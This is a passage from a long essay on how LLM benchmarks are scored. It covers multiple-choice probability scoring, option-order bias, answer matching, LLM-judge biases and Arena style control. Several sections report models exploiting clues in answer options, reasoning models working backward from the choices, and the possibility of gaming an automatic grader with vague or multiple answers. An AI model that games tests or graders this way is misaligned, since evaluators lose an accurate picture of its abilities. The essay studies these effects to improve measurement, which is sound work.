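For LLaMA-2-7B, sequence scoring matched the model's written answer on 26.5% of the questions, about the rate expected by chance with four options. Even for LLaMA-2-70B-chat, label scoring picked a different option from the written answer on about one question in six. Lyu and colleagues conclude that probability-based scores are a doubtful guide to what a model will tell users. On Belebele, a reading test, agreement dropped further when the prompt included solved examples, as MMLU prompts often do.

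Much of this disagreement does not affect the score. In one MMLU question, the model must decide whether the narrator does something clearly immoral in each of two scenarios, braking hard to avoid a ball and teaching children the xylophone. The probability methods picked "not wrong, wrong" and the written response picked "wrong, not wrong". Both are incorrect, so the model gets no point either way. Weak models miss most MMLU questions, and there is little reason for their wrong answers to match across methods. When LLaMA-2-70B-chat answered correctly, agreement with its written answers was higher, at 89.8% for label scoring and 85.4% for sequence scoring.

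The methods agree much more on how the models rank than on individual answers. Across all ten models, accuracy on written answers has a rank correlation of 0.96 with accuracy under sequence scoring and 0.77 with accuracy under label scoring. Sequence scoring ranks the five chat models in the same order as their written answers do, even though it often selected different options.

Two common scoring methods change how far apart the models look. The best and worst of the five chat models are 21 points apart in their written answers, but sequence scoring understates that gap at 15 points and label scoring exaggerates it at 27. Mistral-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-13B-chat are practically tied when they write their answers, but label scoring puts Mistral 12 points behind.

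Lyu and colleagues also correlated scores on individual MMLU subjects with Arena ratings, for the five models that had both. World religions, politics, business and public relations were among the subjects that correlated best, and college mathematics, formal logic and college physics were among the worst. Every MMLU subject uses the same format, so if the difference is real, it points to subject matter. Public relations also correlated well with human ratings in the Llama 2 study. But the list is weak evidence at most. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of at least 0.9 about once in 24 cases, so a couple of the 57 subjects would reach that level by chance.

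### The order and wording of the options

A model may also change its answer when the options are reordered. The usual explanation, described in *Open-LLM-Leaderboard* (Myrzakhan, Bsharat and Shen, 2024), is that models give some option letters a higher probability before they take the content into account.

A preference for one letter is often harmless on average. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers and picks A on all the other questions. If A is correct on a quarter of those, the model scores 70%, the same as random guessing would give on average. If A is correct on 30% of them, it scores 72%. A model that knows 95% of the answers would gain only a quarter of a point from the same imbalance. Letter preferences should therefore matter less for today's leading models than they did for small models in 2023, although a quarter of a point can still decide which of two nearly tied models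 ranks higher.

Accuracy doesn't measure how stable a model's answers are. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) therefore studies order sensitivity separately, partly by measuring how often answers change when the options are reordered. It also describes a fix that changes how the model attends to the options and numbers their positions, so that their order can't affect the output. A simpler precaution is to place the correct answer under each letter equally often.

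Wording is a problem mainly for sequence scoring, because two phrases with the same meaning can have very different probabilities. "The money supply grows" and "the stock of money expands" would both answer the Federal Reserve question, but a model that has rarely seen the second phrase will assign it a lower probability. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) isolates this effect by training models on the same facts in different wordings or languages, so knowledge can't explain any difference in their scores on the same test. A developer whose training text happens to be worded like the benchmark would gain an advantage that no user would notice.

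### Grading what the model wrote

Generation scoring, now the usual method for chat models, depends instead on the program that reads the response. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such programs work. The team collected responses from 36 open models on 15 benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC, and told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. A pattern-matching program graded each response, and then a large language model, given the official answer, graded the same responses by meaning. The language model's grades matched 97.5% of 3,212 human judgments.

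On multiple-choice tests, pattern matching scored Qwen-3 32B 23.8 points too low, dropping it about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. Qwen-3 14B lost 19.3 points and 13 places. The four Gemma-3 models' scores moved by 0.3 points at most, so each rose about five or six places as others fell. Qwen-3 32B nearly always included the required closing words. The pattern-matching program usually found the model's final answer but failed to match it with the official one, as could happen if a model wrote "(A) luster" where the program expected only "A".

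If two models answered equally well, but one wrote like Gemma-3 27B and the other like Qwen-3 32B, strict grading would put them about 24 points apart, and a short-answer benchmark would greatly overstate the difference between them. Larger models don't always lose fewer points, since Qwen-3 4B lost only 3.2 on the same tests.

Newer models have the same problem. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) tested several on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and required an immediate answer in a set format. The three Mistral 3 models and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often wrote the right kind of answer in a form that the strict scoring rule rejected. They put the letter in bold or angle brackets, or gave the option's text without its letter. Qwen3.5-122B usually left out the box that the prompt asked for. The study therefore used a more flexible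 scoring program for its main comparisons.

Following a format is a useful skill, especially when other software has to read the output. But most people who look up an MMLU score want to know how much a model knows and how well it reasons. A small model can now grade an answer's content separately from its format. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a grader with 210 million parameters that agreed with the meaning-based marks on 98.5% of MMLU responses, compared with 88.1% for pattern matching.

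### Clues in the options

Better grading doesn't help if the options contain a choice-only shortcut, a clue that lets a model pick the right one without using the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured such shortcuts by training Qwen3-4B, a small model, to find the correct option without seeing the question. They tested it on items kept out of its training.

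| Test | Random guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

The HellaSwag result is surprising because adversarial filtering was meant to remove this kind of clue from the dataset. The filter removed the clues that a 2019 classifier could detect, and a modern model evidently detects more. GoldenSwag, a later subset of HellaSwag that another group selected for better quality, did worse on this measure.

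MMLU-Pro has a similar history. Its makers used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number of options per question from four to ten, which should make guessing harder. Yet the correct answer could be picked from the options alone, without the question, more often than in MMLU. In one biology question, the correct option is a much longer list than the others. In a question about the change in entropy of a gas, nine options end in J/K and the correct one is "0", with no unit.

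These figures show how much information the options contain, but a chat model may use little of it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model that can exploit such clues won't necessarily do so when it is also given the question. And a clue doesn't improve the score on a question the model would answer correctly anyway.

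Some models do use the clues without being trained to. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models the answer options from 15 benchmarks without the questions. Every model did significantly better than chance on ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physics, which were the three easiest benchmarks to exploit. Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length in writing before they answer, did better than the others. The best, Qwen3 32B, scored 13 points above chance across all the benchmarks.

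*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* proposes to correct for this by scoring how much the question changes the probabilities of the options, so that an option gets less credit for being attractive by itself. The correction for common words in sequence scoring is similar.

Shortcuts make scores too high. If every model gains the same number of points, the gaps and the ranking don't change, but the gaps shrink if weaker models gain more and grow if stronger ones do. Researchers can find out which models gain more by testing them without the answer options.

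### The same questions without options

Myrzakhan and colleagues did this with nine benchmarks. GPT-4 first removed questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following statements is true?" It kept questions such as one asking for the result of a short Python expression. Almost 24,000 of the 42,000 questions remained. The models answered each in both formats, and GPT-4 compared their free-form answers with the official ones. The results below cover the three benchmarks discussed here, plus an average over the eight benchmarks other than HellaSwag.

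| Test | Options shown? | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Mistral Large | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | yes | 95.5% | 97.5% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| ARC | no | 82.7% | 75.5% | 72.3% | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| HellaSwag | yes | 91.0% | 96.0% | 81.8% | 63.8% | 69.1% |
| HellaSwag | no | 24.4% | 20.8% | 24.5% | 30.0% | 25.7% |
| MMLU | yes | 87.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 71.3% | 65.7% |
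| MMLU | no | 74.8% | 70.2% | 68.8% | 65.4% | 56.0% |
| Average of eight | yes | 88.4% | 88.3% | 80.3% | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| Average of eight | no | 65.9% | 62.5% | 60.8% | 60.3% | 54.1% |

On HellaSwag, the five models rank in exactly the reverse order when the options are removed. This is weak evidence about their common sense, because a grader that accepts only the official ending marks other good continuations as wrong. In the item about the bearded man, he could sensibly comb his beard or put on shaving cream, but the official ending has him start to shave. HellaSwag can't be graded without its options. Myrzakhan and colleagues concluded that it doesn't suit open questions and left it out of their leaderboard.

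On the other eight tests, scores dropped by about 22 points on average without answer options, but the order of the five models didn't change. The gap between the best and worst models narrowed slightly, from 12.6 points to 11.9. Whether the gap widened on a given test depended on how close scores had been to the ceiling. On ARC, where all five models had scored about 90% or more, it grew from 7.5 to 10.4 points, and Claude dropped from first place to third. On MMLU, where scores had been further from the ceiling, it shrank from 21.6 to 18.7 points.

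The best example of a difference hidden by the answer options is between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which scored 0.1 points apart with options and 3.4 points apart without them. However, a version of GPT-4 both chose the questions and graded the answers. The researchers compared its grades with human ones on only 100 responses. Agreement was good, but a slight bias toward GPT-4's own phrasing could account for part of a gap this small.

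### Matching answers instead of picking them

In the grading method that Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, a model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as a reference answer. The second model mostly has to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit, which is easier than judging whether an answer is true without a reference.

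To compare grading methods, they used Scott's $\pi$, a measure of how well two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. If the first grader marks a share $p$ of the responses correct, the second marks a share $q$, and they give the same verdict on a share $P_o$, then

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2 + \left(1 - \frac{p+q}{2}\right)^2$$

Here $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means the graders always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

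The researchers began with difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, because a program can reliably check written answers to them. For Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice agreed poorly with the check of its written answers, with a $\pi$ of 0.26. In most of the mismatches, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the right answer. Showing the model one option at a time and asking whether it was correct raised $\pi$ to 0.43. Sequence scoring without the options in the prompt reached only 0.07. Answer matching with a model of 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek V3, which is about 400 times larger, reached 0.98 when given the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

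MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond have answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded responses from four leading models by hand. The results followed the same pattern. Answer matching agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. LLM judges without a reference answer did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple choice did worst.

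Multiple choice can rank models correctly even when $\pi$ is low. Suppose a model can write the correct answer to 50% of the questions, and with options it gets all of those right plus another 30%. The two formats then agree on 70% of the questions, chance agreement is 54.5%, and $\pi$ is only 0.34. If the options helped every model in the same way, $\pi$ would be just as low for each of them, but the ranking would be perfect. Changes in rank therefore matter more than a low $\pi$ for choosing between models.

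Chandak and colleagues ranked 17 models with and without answer options and found several statistically significant changes in rank. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise without the options. DeepSeek's R1-Distill Llama 70B and Google's Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. The researchers think the commercial models rose because their developers optimize them for chat. That explanation would fit the complaint about short-answer benchmarks well, but the researchers didn't test it, and these models differ in much besides post-training.

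Answer matching also gave the best models more room to improve. On GPQA Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points and the best model got about 60%. But only 126 questions remained after the researchers removed those with several possible answers or too little detail. A 60% score on 126 questions has a margin of error of almost 9 points either way, so the extra room doesn't make it much easier to separate models with similar scores. The same filtering removed many MMLU-Pro questions about law, history and psychology, so the change of format also shifted the subject matter toward science and calculation.

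*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) points out that removing the options moves part of the difficulty from the question to the grader. A model could try to game an automatic grader by answering vaguely or by listing several answers, one of which might match. Chandak and colleagues didn't test for this. Cost is no longer much of an objection to answer matching. In their tests, it cost about as much as multiple choice, and sometimes less, because models wrote longer responses when they saw options, often solving the problem first and then going through the choices one by one.

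### Chatbots on the news, and doctors' cases

In the most useful recent comparison, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial chatbots with web search about facts in that day's BBC reports in six languages. One question was which city was hosting a round of peace talks. The main test had five options per question. For one day's questions, the researchers also ran a version without options, in which three LLM judges compared the responses with the correct answers. The judges were unanimous on 94.7% of the responses.

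Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 71% without them. Random guessing explains only about 6 points of that 16-point drop, because a model that knew 71% of the answers and guessed the rest among five options would score about 77%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the wrong options to a design that should keep models from succeeding by elimination, but the options probably still helped a chatbot that had found only part of the story.

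The drop was about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4, 15 for GPT-5 and 22 for GPT-4o mini, the oldest and weakest of the six. The gap between Grok 4 and GPT-4o mini was about nine points wider without options. Multiple choice understated that difference by more than the guessing formula would predict. The models ranked in the same order in both formats, whichever judge graded the answers. Gemini 3 Pro's figure comes from 100 questions instead of 150 because some of its data were missing.

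Answer options can also lower a model's score. In one item from the main test, GPT-5 gave A as its final answer and then correctly explained that the answer was D. Such formatting failures made up 9% of all the errors.

In medicine, changing the format helped in some cases and hurt in others. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six difficult patient cases, each in a multiple-choice and a free-response version with the same images and clinical question. Of the 42 resulting pairs of verdicts, 16 differed between formats. In ten pairs the model failed with options and passed without them, and in six it did the opposite. Six of the ten came from a single case about a worn cervical spine, which all seven models passed in free response but only one passed with options. The results therefore don't show that either format is generally easier, but they do show that a pass in one is weak evidence of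 a pass in the other, at least on hard cases.

### Thinking before the options appear

The point at which a model sees the options may matter as much as whether it sees them. A person who solves an equation and then looks for the result among four choices is doing roughly what the test intends. Someone who reads the choices first can try each one in the equation or rule out the implausible ones.

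Raman and colleagues tested these cases separately. In one condition, a model reasoned in writing with the question and the options in view. In another, it saw only the question and answered in its own words. In a third, it reasoned about the question alone, then saw the options and picked one without further reasoning. The 15 benchmarks included ARC, MMLU, and mathematics and economics problems that normally have no options.

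When large models could reason with the options in view, their scores were typically 30 to 40 points higher than in free response, and the difference was larger still for reasoning models. To allow for lucky guesses, the researchers defined exploitation as

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT}\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

where $A_{MC}$ is accuracy with the options in view, $A_{FT}$ is accuracy in free response and $k$ is the number of options. This is the multiple-choice score minus the score that the free-response result and random guessing would produce together. For example, a model that gets 60% in free response should reach 70% on a four-option test by guessing the rest. If it scores 90%, its exploitation is 20 points.

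Some of the benefit of seeing the options might be harmless, as when a model makes a small arithmetic slip and corrects it by picking the nearest option. But this explained just 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options. The models apparently made heavier use of the options, by testing or eliminating them.

When models had to reason before they saw the options, multiple choice remained a good proxy for their free-response performance. The problem is therefore less that models pick an answer than that they can work backward from the options. A benchmark could keep multiple choice and its easy grading, but show the options only after the model has reasoned. This is hardest to enforce on the models that benefit most from working backward, because a reasoning model will usually start to think again when the options arrive. The researchers could prevent this with Qwen3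 because its reasoning can be turned off.

Two popular repairs worked less well. Replacing the correct option with "no other option is correct" in some questions reduced exploitation and lowered most models' scores by 2 to 15 points. But when reasoning models were shown only the options, they chose this answer 56% of the time, though it was correct only 25% of the time, apparently because they treated it as a trick question. Harder wrong options, as in MMLU-Pro, made the test harder for most models to exploit, but reasoning models still found clues. A summary of the later conference version, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, adds that the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made.

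The gap of 30 to 40 points is probably an overestimate. Raman and colleagues graded free answers with a program rather than a language model, and they marked a number wrong if it was slightly off in a digit the model didn't need to give. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found errors in pattern matching, which suggests that such a program would miss some correct responses. Raman and colleagues tried to limit this problem by including only questions whose official answers the program could handle.

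Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% when given the options, so the larger ones had little room to outscore the smaller ones. Their advantage appeared in free response. OpenAI's o3, for instance, got 77% of the free-response questions right. Guessing at random on the rest would raise that to about 83% on a four-option test. A weaker model that used the options skillfully could therefore score close to o3 on multiple choice even if it was far behind in free response.

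### How much the format explains

Some researchers want to reform multiple-choice testing. They argue that it can't test writing or subjective judgment, doesn't resemble what users ask for, and covers only part of what it means to know something. They want models to write their own answers and explain them, as students do in written exams. Where multiple choice is still useful, they would adopt professional exam writers' rules for drafting good questions and methods for finding items that are faulty, too easy or solvable by a trick.

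The experiments support the practical half of this program. Giving models answer options raises their scores, sometimes by 20 points or more, and brings strong models closer to the maximum. It can also narrow the gap between chat models, as it did for Grok 4 and GPT-4o mini. But models often rank in the same order with or without options, as the six news chatbots did, and the five models in Myrzakhan and colleagues' average over eight tests. The multiple-choice format sometimes widens gaps too, most clearly when a strict scoring program rejects one model's way of writing a correct answer.

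Giving models answer options therefore has too small an effect to explain the larger disagreements between benchmarks and open-ended tests. The answer-matching results give no reason to think that removing MMLU's options would turn the FLAN v2 model's small lead over Guanaco into the very large deficit it had on the Vicuna prompts.

A more basic limit is that answers to factual questions are short even when the model writes them itself. Chandak and colleagues instructed their grader to check only whether the response matched the reference, so clarity earns no credit, as in multiple choice. They acknowledge that answer matching can't grade a summary or a translation, because such tasks have too many good results to list. They recommend that new benchmarks follow SimpleQA, a factual test whose makers asked for questions with one indisputable, short answer. Such questions make grading more reliable,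 but they also make the test even less like writing a cover letter or a bedtime story.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models questions with no single right answer, such as to name a tree, a flower or a color, first in one word and then with no limit on length. When most models gave the same one-word answer, it usually remained the most common answer without the limit. Oak, for example, made up 94% of the one-word answers and 95% of the free ones. Painters were an exception, since the most common answer changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. The study also ranked the models in each format by how unusual their choices were, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.58. With so many models, that is good evidence that a length limit changes how individual models compare, even on a trivial request.

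The longer replies did not necessarily give a more accurate ranking. In a pilot, the researchers tried to measure how much the models' free-form answers differed in content, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 came out as the most unusual. They then read its replies and found that the difference came from wordiness and formatting. When answers were limited to one word, ERNIE was in the more conventional half of the models.

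## Whether preferred answers are better or only better presented

Open-ended tests can show wide gaps between chat models whose benchmark scores are close, as votes in *RSI Arena* did for MiniMax's and DeepSeek's models. Such a gap is evidence against the benchmark only if the preferred answers are better. Voters and LLM judges may also respond to length, layout or a confident tone, and in *RSI Arena* the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes.

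### How often GPT-4 and people agree

Much of the trust in LLM judges comes from Zheng and colleagues' work on MT-Bench. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models, then checked GPT-4's verdicts against about 3,000 of these votes. When neither side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts.

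It may seem odd that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with one another. Suppose that each person picks the majority's favorite with probability $q$. Two people then make the same choice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, while a judge that always picks the majority's favorite agrees with a random person with probability $q$. For the MT-Bench voters,

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.81 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \approx 0.89$$

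Even a judge that matched the majority every time would therefore reach only about 89%, and GPT-4's 85% is not far below that.

GPT-4 agreed with people almost 100% of the time when one model was much stronger than the other, but only about 70% when the two were close. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed that person GPT-4's verdict. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. GPT-4's explanation may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may only have been persuasive.

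Agreement can't settle whether the preferred answer is better. If a wrong answer looks good, GPT-4 and a graduate student may both choose it.

### Order, padding and wrong mathematics

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the answers affected a model's verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of similar quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs and favored whichever answer came first for 30%. An early version of Claude favored the first answer for 75%.

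"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether model judges prefer padded answers. It used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list, and the reworded copy was added before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten with no new information. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

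GPT-4 did much worse at grading mathematics. It graded pairs of answers to ten questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 comparisons. It could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to work out the solution before grading cut the failures to six. Having it solve the problem without seeing the two answers, and then giving it that solution as a reference, cut them to three.

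Model judges may also favor their own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude's was 25% higher when Claude was the judge, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to establish a bias.

Not every error exaggerates the differences between models. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI judges for the same verdicts 50 times over on 29 tasks, and on average their preference flipped 13.6% of the time. If a judge reverses its verdicts at random at that rate, a model that deserves to win 70% of its comparisons will win

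$$0.70 \times 0.864 + 0.30 \times 0.136 \approx 65\%$$

Random errors make models look more alike. A preference for long answers is more dangerous because it consistently favors the same model, which can widen a real gap or create one between two equally good models.

### Newer judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the MT-Bench comparison with 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Excluding ties, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time. The newest models did no better than GPT-4 did in 2023, as one would expect if disagreement among the voters limits how often any judge can agree with them.

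Norman and colleagues object that raw agreement doesn't correct for chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa, on which the judges score only 0.38 to 0.51. These scores make the judges look worse than they are. If the two answers in a pair win equally often, correcting for chance lowers 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the percentage leaves out and kappa seems to include.

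The old biases now vary more between judge models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no preference for either position, while Qwen 3 8B favored one position over the other by 69% to 31%. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts on every repeat, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is fair. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length was about 0.01 or less for all 21 judges, a big change from 2023. But the test used only one set of instructions, and nobody had padded the answers on purpose, so a developer might still gain by training a model to write at length.

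For a leaderboard, the order of the models matters more than any single verdict. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* reports an average rank correlation (tau) of 0.48 with Arena's ranking, with values from 0.32 to 0.58 depending on which model is the fixed opponent. OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, was the worst opponent because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts gave no information about how the others compare.

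But the fixed opponent explains little of the disagreement with people. The same rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with the judge's ranking from comparing every pair of models. Either the judge and Arena's voters favor different kinds of answers, or the test's prompts, which are harder than most, suit different models. The test also has too few prompts to separate closely matched models. A test of this kind needs between 1,000 and 1,400 prompts to detect reliably that one model is better in 55% of the comparisons that distinguish the two.

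### Models that copied ChatGPT's manner

The clearest case of popular answers that weren't better comes from 2023, when many groups were training small open models on ChatGPT's output. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built several such models from GPT-2 and LLaMA, using up to 150 million tokens of text. Most of the text came from conversations that users had shared online, as did Vicuna's training data.

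About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends. The researchers were also impressed until they tested the models on specific skills.

On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge with short answers, LLaMA-13B scored 20% before training on imitation data and 15% after it. ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitation models also didn't improve on MMLU or on HumanEval, a programming test, and adding more imitation data didn't help.

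The imitators had learned ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after it. A second answer from ChatGPT also used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a user asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. The imitator's reply, like ChatGPT's, has an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but Gudibande and colleagues call its content completely inaccurate. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had trouble noticing the errors.

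Parts of this evidence are weak. The 70% figure includes ties. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a model trained to answer in full sentences can lose points without losing any knowledge. Training on shared ChatGPT conversations can improve more than a model's style, as Vicuna's gains on MMLU showed. The raters also picked up on ability, since they gave higher ratings to imitators built on larger base models.

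Still, the imitators remained far behind ChatGPT on every kind of checkable skill that the researchers tested. In this case, the short-answer tests revealed the gap, while the preference ratings made the models look more alike than they were. LLM judges have this problem too. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared their preferences with results on a large collection of benchmarks and found that the preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of alignment.

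### Taking length and formatting out of the score

One response is to estimate how much presentation contributes to a model's score and remove it. Arena's version, style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. (LMSYS is the research group that started Chatbot Arena.) With length as the only feature, the model becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma z)}}, \qquad z \propto \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

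where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two answers and $\gamma$ measures how strongly voters respond to the difference. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as almost equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The fitting procedure estimates $\gamma$ and all the strengths together. The leaderboard then shows only the strengths, which are the ratings the models would be expected to earn if their answers were equally long.

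LMSYS compared four style features on a common scale. Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in length gives a 56% chance of winning, while a one-unit advantage in bold text gives a 50.5% chance.

Three models that shared sixth place in August 2024 ended up far apart:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
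|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top two models kept their places in the ranking. Many users had wondered why the small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and presentation seems to be a large part of the reason.

Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) later extended the method in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* to include the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds.

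Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, made a similar correction for an LLM judge. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. Their regression explains each verdict by the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\, h(L_m - L_b) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

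Here $m$ is the model, $b$ is the baseline, $\theta$ is general strength, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The function $h$ flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for only a little more than a large one. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" shows why win rates need to be corrected for answer length. With only the prompt changed, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible. Correcting for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

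Correcting for length also changed how some models ranked. Mixtral 8x7B had a higher ordinary win rate than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (18.3% to 15.8%) but a lower corrected one (23.7% to 30.2%). Claude 2.1 had almost the same ordinary win rate as that version of GPT-4, at 15.7%, but its corrected rate was about five points lower. Removing the effect of length can therefore reveal a difference as well as shrink one. The rank correlation with Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

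A developer could game the length correction by cutting short the answers on which a model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to their length. Dubois and colleagues added a small penalty on the length term to prevent this.

### When length is part of the quality

An answer may be longer because it contains more of what the user needs. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. The regression deducts the same amount for useful explanation as for padding. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that positive-sounding answers may also be better ones. Structure can also be useful in itself. Numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf more than the same facts in one long paragraph.

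The AlpacaEval results give this reply some support. If length were only a matter of presentation and the correction worked perfectly, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers would have had a corrected win rate of 50%, but their rate was 41.9%. The short answers had probably lost some useful content, although the correction may also not have fully removed the effect of the judge's preference for detail.

Benchmarks provide a rough check on what the corrections remove, but the results are mixed. On the French voting site, adjusting for length and language as well as formatting made the ranking agree less with GPQA Diamond, as would be expected if the adjustment had removed some real ability. But MixEval-Hard agreed better with Arena's style-controlled ranking than with its ordinary one.

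A more direct approach is to check whether an answer's length suits the task. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) uses 112 everyday writing tasks, such as emails and social media posts, each with a target word range. A model loses points only for exceeding the upper limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median answer was 28% below the upper limit, but three of its replies ran to more than 2,100 words when the prompt asked for 25 to 70, which is too long to count as thoroughness.

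*SlopBench* also counts repeated openings, monotonous paragraph lengths and stock phrases. It measures presentation separately, which seems right, but its overall ranking of 18 models is sensitive to how its four measures are weighted. Roongta and colleagues tried 500 random sets of weights, and none kept the full order. The votes they collected on which of two texts was sloppier were too noisy to confirm or refute the ranking.

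### Competing for votes

Developers have a reason to optimize for a preference rating once it matters commercially. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes how some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Arena and published only the best one's score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release. Several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

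Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good, because the winner is usually the version that got the luckiest votes. For $N$ identical models whose ratings have a standard error of $\sigma$, the expected highest rating exceeds the true one by about $1.5\sigma$ when $N$ is 10 and $2\sigma$ when $N$ is 27. If the standard error is 10 points, the highest rating is too high by about 15 points in the first case and 20 in the second, on average.

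The researchers tried this on Arena by entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. In a simulation, the gain from private testing was bigger, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20 versions.

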